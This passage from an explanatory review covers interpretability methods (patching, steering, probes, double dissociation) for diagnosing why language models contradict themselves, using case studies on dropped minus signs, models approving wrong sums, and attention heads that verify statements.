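All six measures were higher when both answers were right. The first averaged 0.552 in those pairs and 0.499 in the others, and the second averaged 0.316 and 0.272. A simple classifier using all six measures classified the pairs correctly 76 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. (The paper's abstract gives 78.) The similarity of the attention heads' importance rankings predicted the group about as well alone as all six measures did together.

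Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take this as direct evidence that consistent answers use overlapping mechanisms and inconsistent ones do not. But the result is only a correlation, because they did not change the overlap to see whether the answers changed. A familiar fact might activate the same strong components in both formats and also be easier to get right in both, which would produce the same pattern. A fact's position in the long answer could also produce it, since later facts are more often wrong and the model generates them in a context less like the short question. The groups also differ by design, because the inconsistent one always includes a wrong answer. A better test would patch activations from the correct short answer into the long one and check whether the wrong date becomes right.

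### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the model's activations $h$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Steering is a stricter test than locating a component, because the researcher has to predict which way the output will move. To test linked outputs, the researcher can steer with a direction that makes the model drop the minus sign from its answer to 3 − 8, then check whether the model still says the result is negative. If both outputs change, they probably depend on a common representation. If only the written answer changes, the judgment about the sign must depend on something else. Kumaran and colleagues reasoned this way when steering at an answer's first token left the model's stated confidence unchanged.

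A probe may be able to read a decision, such as the choice of sign, from a direction that gives little control over the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that an item's broader category was linearly readable in all four models it studied, but in Qwen3 14B the same directions only weakly controlled which words the model predicted.

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but the model might not rely on that direction when it isn't being steered. Steering too strongly can also damage the model in general, and the damage may look like a specific effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features, they guarded against this by comparing them with equally large random sets and checking that the model still answered "True" or "False". At one setting, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False"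 and only 4 from "False" to "True". General damage would be less likely to shift answers so consistently one way.

### Double dissociation

All these interventions are more informative when a researcher uses them to look for a double dissociation, in which one disturbance damages output A but not B and another damages B but not A. The idea comes from the study of brain injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example, in which damage to one brain area impairs speech production and damage to another impairs speech comprehension.

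A result in only one direction is much weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. Suppose a single mechanism produces both the sign and the size, and a disturbance halves its strength. If the sign needs most of that strength and the size needs little, accuracy on the sign might fall from 95 to 60 percent while accuracy on the size falls only from 99 to 97. The disturbance would seem to have hit a separate sign mechanism, even though the sign is just the harder task. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, which discusses experiments that disrupt brain areas with magnetic pulses, similarly warns that one task may be less sensitive than the other or its process harder to measure.

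The second direction rules this out. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. Suppose a single process of strength $p$ drives both outputs, so that performance is $f(p)$ on A and $g(p)$ on B, and neither gets worse as $p$ rises. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be its strength under the two disturbances:

$$f(p_1) < f(p_2) \;\Rightarrow\; p_1 < p_2, \qquad g(p_1) > g(p_2) \;\Rightarrow\; p_1 > p_2$$

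Both conclusions cannot hold, so no single process of this kind can explain the results.

In the largest example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects, replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the problem, and tested the model on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks from other domains.

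Disturbing the neurons for one kind of task mainly lowered accuracy on tasks of the same kind. When the neurons were for language tasks, accuracy fell by 20.4 percent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 percent in the remaining domains. When they were for formal reasoning, it fell by 32.0 percent on other formal reasoning tasks and by 3.0 percent elsewhere. The models' text was consistent with these results. Models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly, while those without their physical reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

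These results suggest that outputs as different as grammar and arithmetic have separate mechanisms, but that linked outputs within one domain share them. Han and colleagues group arithmetic, logic and code as formal reasoning, and found that disturbing one of these tasks usually harmed the others. The most important neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent across domains. A modest overlap can accompany a large shared effect, which is another reason to test by intervention.

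The two disturbances should also be about equally severe. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) studies whether models use different components to understand and to produce the same words. It measures severity by how far a disturbance shifts the model's next-token probabilities overall, and it scores both abilities on a graded scale, which can reveal damage that a right-or-wrong score would hide. The paper still withdraws two of its indices, because one depended on the choice of scale and the other reflected a term that both scores shared.

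*Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks with no separable parts, so a double dissociation does not show that two outputs depend on physically distinct modules. Two outputs could also share their first twenty layers and split only in the last few. Disturbing the late layers would give a double dissociation, while disturbing the early ones would break both outputs. For someone checking a model's answers, it may be enough to know that one output can fail while the other works, but the layer at which each disturbance occurs shows how much computation the two still share.

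### Limits of the tests

Edge attribution assumes that the output changes linearly with an activation. Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate can be wrong for large changes. Hanna and colleagues use a refined version that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, but they note that it is still better at ranking edges than at measuring their effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues add that circuits found this way may be incomplete.

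If either of two attention heads can supply the minus sign on its own, disturbing one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it has no role. This can create a false dissociation, in which two outputs share a head but disturbing it breaks only the output that has no backup. Patching in the opposite direction helps, because restoring either head's clean activations in a corrupted run should bring the minus sign back. When an output needs both heads, disturbing one breaks the output, but restoring one doesn't repair it.

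Some methods analyse a stand-in for the model. Ameisen and colleagues build a more readable replacement model and trace paths through it. In the small model they tested, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the sampled cases. Corrections for a particular prompt can make the outputs match exactly, but the two models may still respond differently to a disturbance, and the differences grow over later layers. The method also takes attention patterns as given. For example, when a model chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the traced paths showed how it produced the "B" but not how it identified the correct date. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the traced paths as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model.

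Most studies, including those by Bertolazzi and colleagues and Han and colleagues, also select prompts that the model answers correctly. This makes sense when the aim is to learn how a task works. But a contradiction involves an error, and the circuit for correct answers may not have been active. A tester should also patch between a case where the outputs agree and a similar one where they don't.

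Most of the models tested are small and open. Hanna and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because of memory and computing limits. Han and colleagues tested much larger models by studying neurons instead of edges, but those models date from 2024 and 2025. Most of the tasks end in one predicted token. Current models often reason at length before they answer, and a circuit for one token covers little of that reasoning. Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a model if they only have access to its text.

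### From test results to an explanation

A tester should first check for random variation, since this only requires repeating questions. To diagnose readout failure, the tester should confirm that the model uses the value a probe reads, for example by removing the probed direction in cases the model answers correctly. If its answers stay the same, the probe may be reading a by-product.

| Test result | Explanation it supports | Remaining doubt |
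|---|---|---|
| The contradiction is no more frequent than disagreement between repeats of one question. | Random variation | A small systematic contradiction may need more repeats to show. |
| A probe reads the right value in the failing cases, and strengthening that value corrects the output. | Readout failure | The steering may have forced the answer by another route. |
| A probe reads the right value, but changing it has no effect on the output in any case. | None yet | The model may not use what the probe reads. |
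| Disturbing A's components changes only A, and disturbing B's changes only B. | Separate mechanisms | The outputs may still share earlier layers. |
| Disturbing A's components changes only A, but there is no clear result in the other direction. | None yet | A may simply be the harder task, or B may have a backup. |
| The circuits overlap heavily, and the shared part alone reproduces both outputs. | Readout failure or random variation, since the mechanism is largely shared | The circuits may come only from cases that the model gets right. |
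| The circuits overlap little, but each performs the other's task well. | Readout failure or random variation, since the circuits are partly interchangeable | The cut-off for including edges may have hidden the overlap. |

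## Checking a number's sign against its size

Jobanputra and colleagues provide the main evidence on models that get a number's size right but its sign wrong. They tested eight pretrained models from four families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Every number in the problems was a single token for the model being tested, so the numbers ranged from 0 to 9 for Gemma-2 and Qwen3 and from 0 to 999 for Llama-3 and OLMo-2. Half of the problems had positive answers, and the other half had negative ones. Each problem appeared in five formats, from a bare equation to a short written instruction.

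Nearly all the models subtracted well when the answer was positive, but accuracy fell sharply when it was negative. OLMo-2-32B, for example, scored above 99 percent on addition but only about 56 percent on subtraction overall, because half the subtraction problems had negative answers and it got most of those wrong. The table covers only problems with negative answers. "Examples" are solved problems placed in the prompt before the question.

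| Model | Sign and size right, no examples | Size right, no examples | Sign and size right, five examples | Size right, five examples | Sign and size right, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.33% | 24.89% | 0.00% | 95.56% | 100.00% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.67% | 33.78% | 0.00% | 92.00% | 100.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.13% | 33.51% | 31.46% | 87.72% | 91.42% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.22% | 49.11% | 1.52% | 90.71% | 99.91% |
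| OLMo-2-13B | 3.70% | 95.55% | 18.97% | 99.09% | 99.54% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.65% | 96.55% | 5.09% | 94.51% | 88.27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.44% | 36.89% | 4.89% | 96.44% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.44% | 72.44% | 55.11% | 90.67% | 100.00% |

Without examples, only the two OLMo-2 models clearly showed the pattern of giving the right size without the sign. OLMo-2-13B got the size right in 95.55 percent of cases but the whole answer right in only 3.70 percent, so about 92 percent of its answers were wrong in the sign alone. Gemma-2-9B got the size wrong in three quarters of cases. Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-8B were near perfect on positive answers but got the size of negative ones right in only a third to a half of cases, so negative answers disrupted the size as well as the sign.

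With five examples, every model got the size right in at least 87 percent of cases, but for most models, accuracy on the sign barely improved or got worse. With ten examples, Gemma-2-9B reached 99.56 percent on size and still got no complete answer right, while Qwen3-14B fell from 64.44 to 15.11 percent on complete answers. The examples corrected the size but not the sign, which is stronger evidence than the scores without examples that a model can get one right and the other wrong.

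Jobanputra and colleagues also rewrote each problem as −b + a, so that 3 − 8 became −8 + 3. The models failed in the same way, even though copying the minus sign at the start of the problem would have given the right sign. The failure therefore isn't specific to the form a − b. The pattern was the same for numbers of two or three tokens, with lower accuracy overall.

The wording may have contributed, because three of the five formats ask for the "difference", which in everyday English often means the gap between two numbers, without a sign. So 5 is arguably a reasonable answer to "find the difference" between 3 and 8. The published accuracies pool the five formats, so they don't show how much the wording matters.

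Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, almost removed the error. Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that the models learned from subtraction problems in the tuning data, and they found such problems, including ones with negative answers, in the data for OLMo-2. But the gain may come partly from a higher limit on output length. The pretrained models could write up to 20 tokens and the tuned ones up to 500, enough to work through the problem before answering.

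### What a probe for the sign can show

Jobanputra and colleagues used probes to recover the sign from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The probes were right 99.7 to 100 percent of the time for single-token numbers and at least 99.1 percent of the time for longer ones. The researchers did not probe either OLMo-2 model, where the missing sign was the clearest fault.

A high score was likely whether or not the models had worked out the sign. The sign of a − b depends only on which number is larger, and a linear probe can make that comparison itself if the activations hold both numbers. Suppose they hold $a$ along one direction and $b$ along another:

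$$x = f(a)\,v_1 + f(b)\,v_2$$

Here $f$ is any function that rises with the number. As long as $v_1$ and $v_2$ point in different directions, training can find weights $w$ for which

$$\langle w, x\rangle = f(a) - f(b)$$

The difference $a - b$ is negative exactly when $a < b$. A probe that subtracts $b$ from $a$ therefore predicts the sign perfectly, although the model has only stored the two numbers in the problem.

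Models store the input numbers in a form that probes can read. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found that a standard probe reads both numbers in a bare addition problem with 96 to 100 percent accuracy. Merin therefore warns that a probe for a computed value may be reading the inputs, and proposes checking whether the value it reads changes when the operation does. To apply this check to the sign, one would train the probe on subtraction and test it on addition with the same numbers. If the probe classifies 3 + 8 as negative, it has learned which number is larger rather than the sign of the result.

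A study of how one model compares numbers shows the problem at work. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers and traced the computation through its 28 layers:

1. By layer 13, the model has stored the size of each number along a direction at that number's position.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream adds the two together along nearly perpendicular directions.
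3. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
4. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons and write the result along a single direction.

After step 2, researchers can already use a linear probe to read which number is larger, before the neurons that make the comparison have run. Patching the direction from step 4 changes the model's answer, which is evidence that the model uses the information read from that direction. The researchers show that these components can change the answer, but not that the model would fail without them.

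A model may also get a comparison wrong when a probe can read the right answer from its activations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to pick the larger of two numbers, one of them in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² and 580). Probes were right 93.5 to 98.9 percent of the time, while the models' own answers were right 50 to 70 percent. Two of the models almost always chose the second number. This gap between probes and answers resembles the missing minus sign and, as evidence, has the same weakness.

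However, the models in that study compared numbers with 100 percent accuracy when both were in the same notation. A model of this kind can thus use the comparison when asked directly, so the missing sign in 3 − 8 is less likely to come from an inability to tell which number is larger.

### Readout failure or separate mechanisms

The subtraction results weakly favour a readout failure, in which the model represents the sign but doesn't use it. Models of this size can compare two plain numbers, tuning restores the sign, and the probe results are consistent with this explanation. But a readout failure would not show whether the sign and the size have separate mechanisms.

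When numbers have more than one digit, the size of their difference, like its sign, depends on which number is larger. Quirke and colleagues give the example 325 − 329. Ordinary column subtraction with borrowing produces 996, and to get the correct digits, 004, the model must in effect subtract 325 from 329. Their small transformers do this by choosing between two versions of each digit, so in those models the sign and the size use the same comparison.

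OLMo-2-13B got the size right for most problems with numbers up to 999, so it must either use the order of the numbers to find the digits and then fail to write the minus sign, or use a rule that ignores order and gives 4 for both 325 − 329 and 329 − 325. The sign and the size share an important part of their mechanism in the first case, but in the second a model could find the size without working out the sign.

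A causal test is still missing. A researcher would look for a direction in the model's activations that represents the comparison during subtraction, as Hindupur and colleagues did for finding the larger number, and replace its value with the one from the reversed problem. If the digits of the answer to 325 − 329 change from 4 to something like 996, the size depends on that comparison. If only the sign changes, the mechanisms for sign and size are separate from that point on. The researcher could also strengthen the direction in cases where the model drops the minus sign. If the sign returned and the digits stayed the same, that would suggest a readout failure. Qwen3-14B would suit this test well because, without examples, it wrote the sign in many cases and omitted it in others.

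An easier test is to subtract the first digit's logit from the minus sign's logit. If this margin is reliably higher for 3 − 8 than for 8 − 3 but stays below zero in both, information about the sign has reached the output and the threshold is in the wrong place, as with the model that answered YES to every logic question. If the margin is about the same in both, the model either lost that information earlier or never produced it.

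### Sign errors inside longer calculations

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) ran many of the causal tests that the subtraction study lacks, but on different problems. They studied instruction-tuned models that make a sign error partway through a long calculation. One task was to find the determinant of a four-by-four grid of numbers, which involves adding four terms with alternating signs. The other was integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign with each use.

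In one determinant, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated every product correctly but wrote a minus before the third term where the method requires a plus. It arrived at

$$345 - 160 + 120 + 18 = 323$$

The third term should have been −120, which gives 83. One wrong character had shifted the result by 240.

Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 cases from five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, including correct solutions for comparison. They kept an error only if the first wrong value had the right size and the wrong sign. The cases can therefore show how a model writes a sign, but not how often it gets the size right and the sign wrong. In an earlier benchmark by the same group, sign errors accounted for 270 of 1,156 failures across ten models. The four weakest models made most of the sign errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none.

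The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign. At every layer, they converted the activations into token scores as if that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens. They then measured how much higher the sign the model had written scored than the opposite sign. This lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 72 to 97 percent of the determinant errors they could analyse and 70 to 100 percent of the integration errors, depending on the model. It also peaked there in 39 of 51 errors by a sixth model, Mistral-Large, which has 675 billion parameters and was too large for the causal tests.

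Correct signs also mostly appeared late, so a late sign does not indicate an error. Nor does it prove that the model chose the sign late, because the logit lens detects a choice only once it resembles an output token, and a model can hold the choice earlier in another form. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the result of comparing two numbers was already present about halfway through the network. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an error carried forward from earlier would have been visible in the middle layers, but their method could have missed it. It is safer to conclude that the model turns its choice into a written sign late.

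### Layers that favour a minus

Agarwal and colleagues describe two kinds of behaviour in the late layers. Stamping pushes towards a minus whichever sign the model is about to write, while amplifying strengthens the sign that is already ahead. To tell them apart, the researchers looked at cases where the model wrote a plus. In Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 75 pushed towards the minus by an average of 0.72 logits in wrong answers and 1.02 in correct ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 pushed towards the plus by about 3 logits in both wrong and correct answers.

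Layer 77 of Qwen also counteracts the stamp, most strongly when the model goes on to write a plus. According to the researchers, Qwen errs when nothing offsets its default bias toward a minus. A layer's role can vary, however. Layer 58 of Gemma-3-27B acted as a stamp when the model got determinants wrong, but as an amplifier when it got them right and in integration.

Across the five models, wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs by about two to one, and none of the layers chosen for the causal tests always pushed the model toward a plus. The pretrained models that leave the minus out choose between a minus and a digit, whereas a model in the middle of a determinant chooses between a minus and a plus, so the two results may not conflict. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the preference for minus comes from mathematical text, where writers mark negative results but rarely put a plus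 before positive ones. They did not measure this in any training data.

On simple arithmetic, layer 78 of Qwen-2.5-72B pushed towards a minus even where the text had a plus, by 1.23 logits in the pretrained version and 1.99 in the instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning therefore strengthened an existing preference. A similar change might help other models write the minus sign when answering 3 − 8, but nobody has tested this.

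A layer that favours a minus sign whatever the calculation is good evidence of a fault specific to the sign. This bias acts like a misplaced threshold, so it fits a readout failure better than a failure to calculate.

### Locating a sign and controlling it

To test whether these layers control the sign, Agarwal and colleagues steered the models away from the minus. They took the difference between the output vectors for "−" and "+", adjusted it for the model's final rescaling step and shortened it to length 1. Calling the result $\hat d$, they changed the output $h$ of two late layers to

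$$h' = h - \alpha\,\langle h, \hat d\rangle\,\hat d$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the part of $h$ that favours one sign over the other, and at higher values it reverses that part. With $\alpha = 3$, the change reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B's answers to integration problems that the earlier analysis had not used. A change of the same strength in a random direction reversed one sign in 923 cases across all the models.

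The success is less surprising than it looks because $\hat d$ comes from the output vectors, so reducing it in the last few layers lowers the minus sign's score almost directly. The edit also damaged correct answers, as the table shows for all the cases steered at $\alpha = 3$.

| Model | Wrong minus reversed, determinants | Wrong minus reversed, integration | Correct minus reversed, determinants | Correct minus reversed, integration |
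|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

In Llama-3.3-70B, the edit reversed nearly every correct minus sign and none of the 118 correct plus signs. It removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong, so a model steered this way would produce fewer wrong minus signs but many more wrong plus signs.

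Phi-4-14B barely responded, although its signs appeared late more consistently than those of any other model. In its determinant errors, the wrong sign typically led by 17.8 logits, or odds of more than 50 million to one. The edit reduced that lead to a little over half its original size, which was far from enough to reverse the sign. About fifteen layers contributed to the wrong sign, and the two steered layers supplied only 19 percent of the MLP layers' total push towards it. Even removing all fifteen contributions lowered the average lead by just 1.34 logits. At four times the usual dose, steering one layer reversed 12 of 57 signs.

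How easily someone can change a sign depends on how strongly the model favors it over the opposite sign and how many other layers support it. Finding the layers where the model writes the sign therefore isn't enough to tell how easy it is to change, because it shows neither of these.

The researchers fixed numerical pass marks for each model before they scored the held-back problems. Of 29 predictions, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one failed outright. The passes include correct predictions that Phi-4 would resist. Four of the near misses came from Gemma-3-27B, where the registered layers were not the strongest. The main results for that model use a pair of layers chosen based on the held-back data. The 29 predictions exclude those for Llama-3.3-70B on integration problems, which were registered separately and met 11 of 12 criteria.

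The main gap in the evidence on sign and size is that these tests measured only the sign token, so they don't show whether the model would have gone on to write the same digits after the sign changed. A double dissociation would also require a disturbance that changes the size but not the sign, and the researchers did not look for one.

### The plain-subtraction control

As a control, Agarwal and colleagues gave the same five models 48 ordinary subtraction problems such as 476 − 675, of which 25 had negative answers. The models wrote the correct sign in 237 of 240 answers, and Gemma-3-27B made all three errors. This agrees with the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models rarely drop the minus sign in plain subtraction, so the control provides little evidence about why pretrained models drop it.

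In four of the models, the lead of the written sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers for every problem, most often in the last layer. Gemma was the exception, with 22 of 48 peaks in the last quarter and most of the others at layer 5. Models therefore commonly write the sign in late layers even when they solve simple subtractions correctly, so this does not depend on the difficulty of determinants or calculus.

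The prompt asked for all the steps and for an explicit "+" or "−" before the final number. A model might already have stated in its working that the result was negative, and could have copied the final sign from there. The control also made the model choose between two signs rather than between a sign and a digit. A test closer to the original error would give a pretrained model only the equation and track its choice between the minus sign and the first digit.

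### Scoring the two parts separately

A tester checking subtraction should record the sign and the size as separate results. OLMo-2-13B would seem almost unable to subtract when the answer is negative if the tester looked only at overall accuracy, and would seem to have no problem if the tester ignored the sign. Before scoring, the tester should convert all negative numbers to one format, whether they are written with a hyphen, a minus sign or the word "negative".

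A program should work out the expected sign from the problem, not from the model's answer. For $a - b$, the answer should be negative if $a < b$ and positive if $a > b$. Adding the answer to $b$ checks the sign and size together, because the sum should equal $a$. If the model writes 3 − 8 = 5, the sum is 8 + 5 = 13 instead of 3. But 8 − 5 = 3, so the size is right and only the sign is wrong.

If the numbers sit inside a word problem that a program can't easily read, the tester can ask the model in a fresh conversation which is larger. The question should use the same notation for both numbers. In the mixed-notation test by Yuchi and colleagues, even GPT-4.1 was wrong about 6 percent of the time, so some mismatches would come from the check itself.

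Longer calculations need a sign check at each step. In a determinant expanded along its first row, the sign before the term for column $j$ is $(-1)^{1+j}$, combined with the sign of the entry. A program can check this from the column number alone, and would have caught Qwen's error at the third term. Checking only the final sign would have missed the error, because 323 and 83 are both positive.

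## Checking an answer against the model's own verdict on it

Testers often ask a model whether an answer is correct, because the question works for any subject and needs no answer key. But a model can approve a wrong answer to an addition problem that it would have solved correctly itself. Bertolazzi and colleagues showed this in four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

Each model read a short word problem with a worked solution, followed by the words "The above reasoning is". The model's next word was its verdict, so it could not write out the sum again first. Every problem involved adding two single-digit numbers with a two-digit total, and the researchers planted errors by replacing the total with another number from 10 to 19. Sometimes they changed it only in the equation or only in the final sentence, so the two stated totals differed. Other times they made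 the same change in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places | Adds the numbers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.53% | 12.39% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 98.99% | 3.37% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.67% | 12.27% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.51% | 40.98% | 100% |

The first two columns of percentages show how often a model both rejected a wrong solution and accepted the correct version paired with it. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25 percent. Three of the four models scored below that when the error appeared twice, because they approved almost everything. Qwen-2.5-Math, which was trained further on mathematics, was the best of the four at finding a single error and the worst at finding a repeated one.

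### Heads that compare digits

This pattern makes sense if the models compare the two totals with each other instead of with the true sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads that make this comparison and call them consistency heads. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one such head in layer 12 attends strongly from a digit in the final sentence to the digit in the same place in the equation when the two match. If the solution contains 16 and then 13, the head responds to the matching 1s but not to the 6 and the 3. If it contains 16 twice, the head responds to both digits, as it does for a correct solution. Other heads respond most to digits that differ.

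To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers ran the models on solutions with the repeated error. They replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads (six in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, two in Qwen-2.5-Math) with patterns from a solution where the two totals differed. They then multiplied the new patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, making the signal stronger than normal. Accuracy rose markedly in all four models. The experiment shows that a few heads can determine the verdict. The intervention doesn't make the models better at checking sums, because it makes the heads signal a mismatch between two numbers that are the same.

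### Carrying the sum back to an early layer

The models had the correct total available while they accepted the wrong one. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained probes on solutions with the repeated error and could read the correct total from the upper layers of all four models. In three of them, the probes did poorly in the middle layers, where the comparison takes place. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, which also detected more of the repeated errors than the other three. That fits the idea that the check fails because the models compute the sum too late for the comparison, although a single model is weak evidence for it.

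The researchers then supplied the missing connection themselves. Qwen-2.5-1.5B reads numbers one digit at a time, so in "5 + 8 = 16" the 1 and the 6 occupy separate positions. The intervention has three steps:

1. Run the model on the faulty solution and store the residual stream at layer 22, at the position of the 1.
2. Add the stored vector to the residual stream at layer 1, at the position of the 6.
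3. Let the model continue to its verdict.

At the 1, the model predicts the next digit, so its upper layers should favour a 3. Adding that information at the position of the 6 puts the expected and written digits in the same place, early enough for the middle layers to compare them.

Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, to above 90 percent, and accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much. The same approach worked well in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini but produced only a modest gain in Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers attribute to the method's simplicity. A repeat of the experiment should also add the stored vector to correct solutions, because merely making the model more likely to answer "invalid" would also increase the number of errors it detects.

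This case is both a readout failure and an example of separate mechanisms, because the verdict depends on components that finish running before the model has computed the total.

Because the errors were planted, the experiment explains how a model can approve someone else's bad arithmetic better than it explains how a model approves its own. These models add single digits perfectly, so they would almost never write "5 + 8 = 16" themselves. When a model makes its own mistake, its upper layers may well hold the same wrong value that it wrote, and carrying that value back would only confirm the error.

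Bertolazzi and colleagues also found their circuits using only solutions that the models judged correctly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits that reproduce a model's successes also reproduce its mistakes. In one task, the language model GPT-2 small must identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The circuits matched the model's choice on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. Adding attention heads missing from one circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, with almost no loss on the correct answers.

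A circuit for successful error detection may likewise leave out whatever makes a model accept an incorrect sum. Patching the consistency heads partly addresses this concern, because the researchers did it on solutions the models usually got wrong.

### Asking whether a banana is yellow

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

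Unlike Anthropic's earlier circuit tracing, the new method also explains attention patterns. It breaks down the attention score, the number that sets how strongly a head attends from one position to another. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that attends and $x_k$ the residual stream at the position it attends to, the score is

$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of learned weights belonging to the head. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each residual stream as a sum of features, $x_q \approx \sum_i a_i u_i$ and $x_k \approx \sum_j b_j u_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features and $u_i$ and $u_j$ their directions. The score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

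$$s \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j$$

A large positive term means the pair makes the head attend more, and a negative term means it makes the head attend less.

Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads on which the same pairs had opposite effects. "Yellow" together with "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" together with "banana" did the reverse. When the concordance heads attend to "banana", they activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". When the discordance heads attend to it, they activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

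The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which don't depend on the autoencoder, also support this account. They tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. Roughly, this means that similar content at two positions raises the attention score in a concordance head and lowers it in a discordance head.

The researchers then strengthened one feature for red and weakened one for yellow in the input to these heads, leaving the text of the yellow banana prompt unchanged. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads together strengthened the effect.

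The concordance heads needed a stronger push to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads needed to turn "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model accepts the statement only if all of them match. They compare this to a person rejecting 24 × 4 = 1023331 at a glance because the number is far too big and is odd. By the same logic, the model should accept a wrong answer that passes every quick test. For 24 × 4, 98 would pass both tests because it is even and close to the right answer, 96.

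The same heads also responded when the model judged a sum. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23, and "No" when the researchers changed the 5 to a 6. Features for numbers 5 apart were active at the "23". They raised the concordance heads' scores when combined with the 5, and the discordance heads' scores when combined with the 6. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first computed the total and then compared it with 23.

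Kamath and colleagues note that this agrees with the earlier work on consistency heads. However, the small models compare two copies of a number, which doesn't show whether the sum is right. Haiku's heads respond to a relation between 18, 5 and 23 that holds only if the sum is right. A check that is separate from the calculation can therefore still be a good one, and the separation may even help, since an error in the calculation won't necessarily carry over into the check.

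### The book comparison

The Decoder's press summary, *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, describes Claude's mechanisms for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming that statement as not "connected to each other". Kamath and colleagues claimed only that, when they traced the yes-or-no question, they found no clear sign of an intermediate step in which the model recalls the colour. They did not trace how Haiku names the colour when asked for it, so they could not measure how much the two mechanisms share. Both presumably depend at least on the model's representation of "banana". The paper by Kamath and colleagues treats validating and computing as distinct mechanisms, but it calls its account of the heads preliminary and leaves open which properties the heads can check.

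Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, gave *MIT Technology Review* a broader interpretation in January 2026. He compared a model that contradicts itself to a book in which the best food is pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17. In his view, it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks, because a book has no opinions.

The comparison helps correct the common mistake of treating a contradiction as a sign that the model is hiding its one real opinion. It fits answers from separate conversations best, since opening page 5 of a book doesn't change page 17. A preference between pizza and pasta is a matter of taste, so nothing pushes the two pages towards agreement. But bananas are yellow, and training rewards a model for getting that right however the question is phrased. This alone can make two separate mechanisms agree nearly all the time, and the comparison doesn't show how often they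 disagree.

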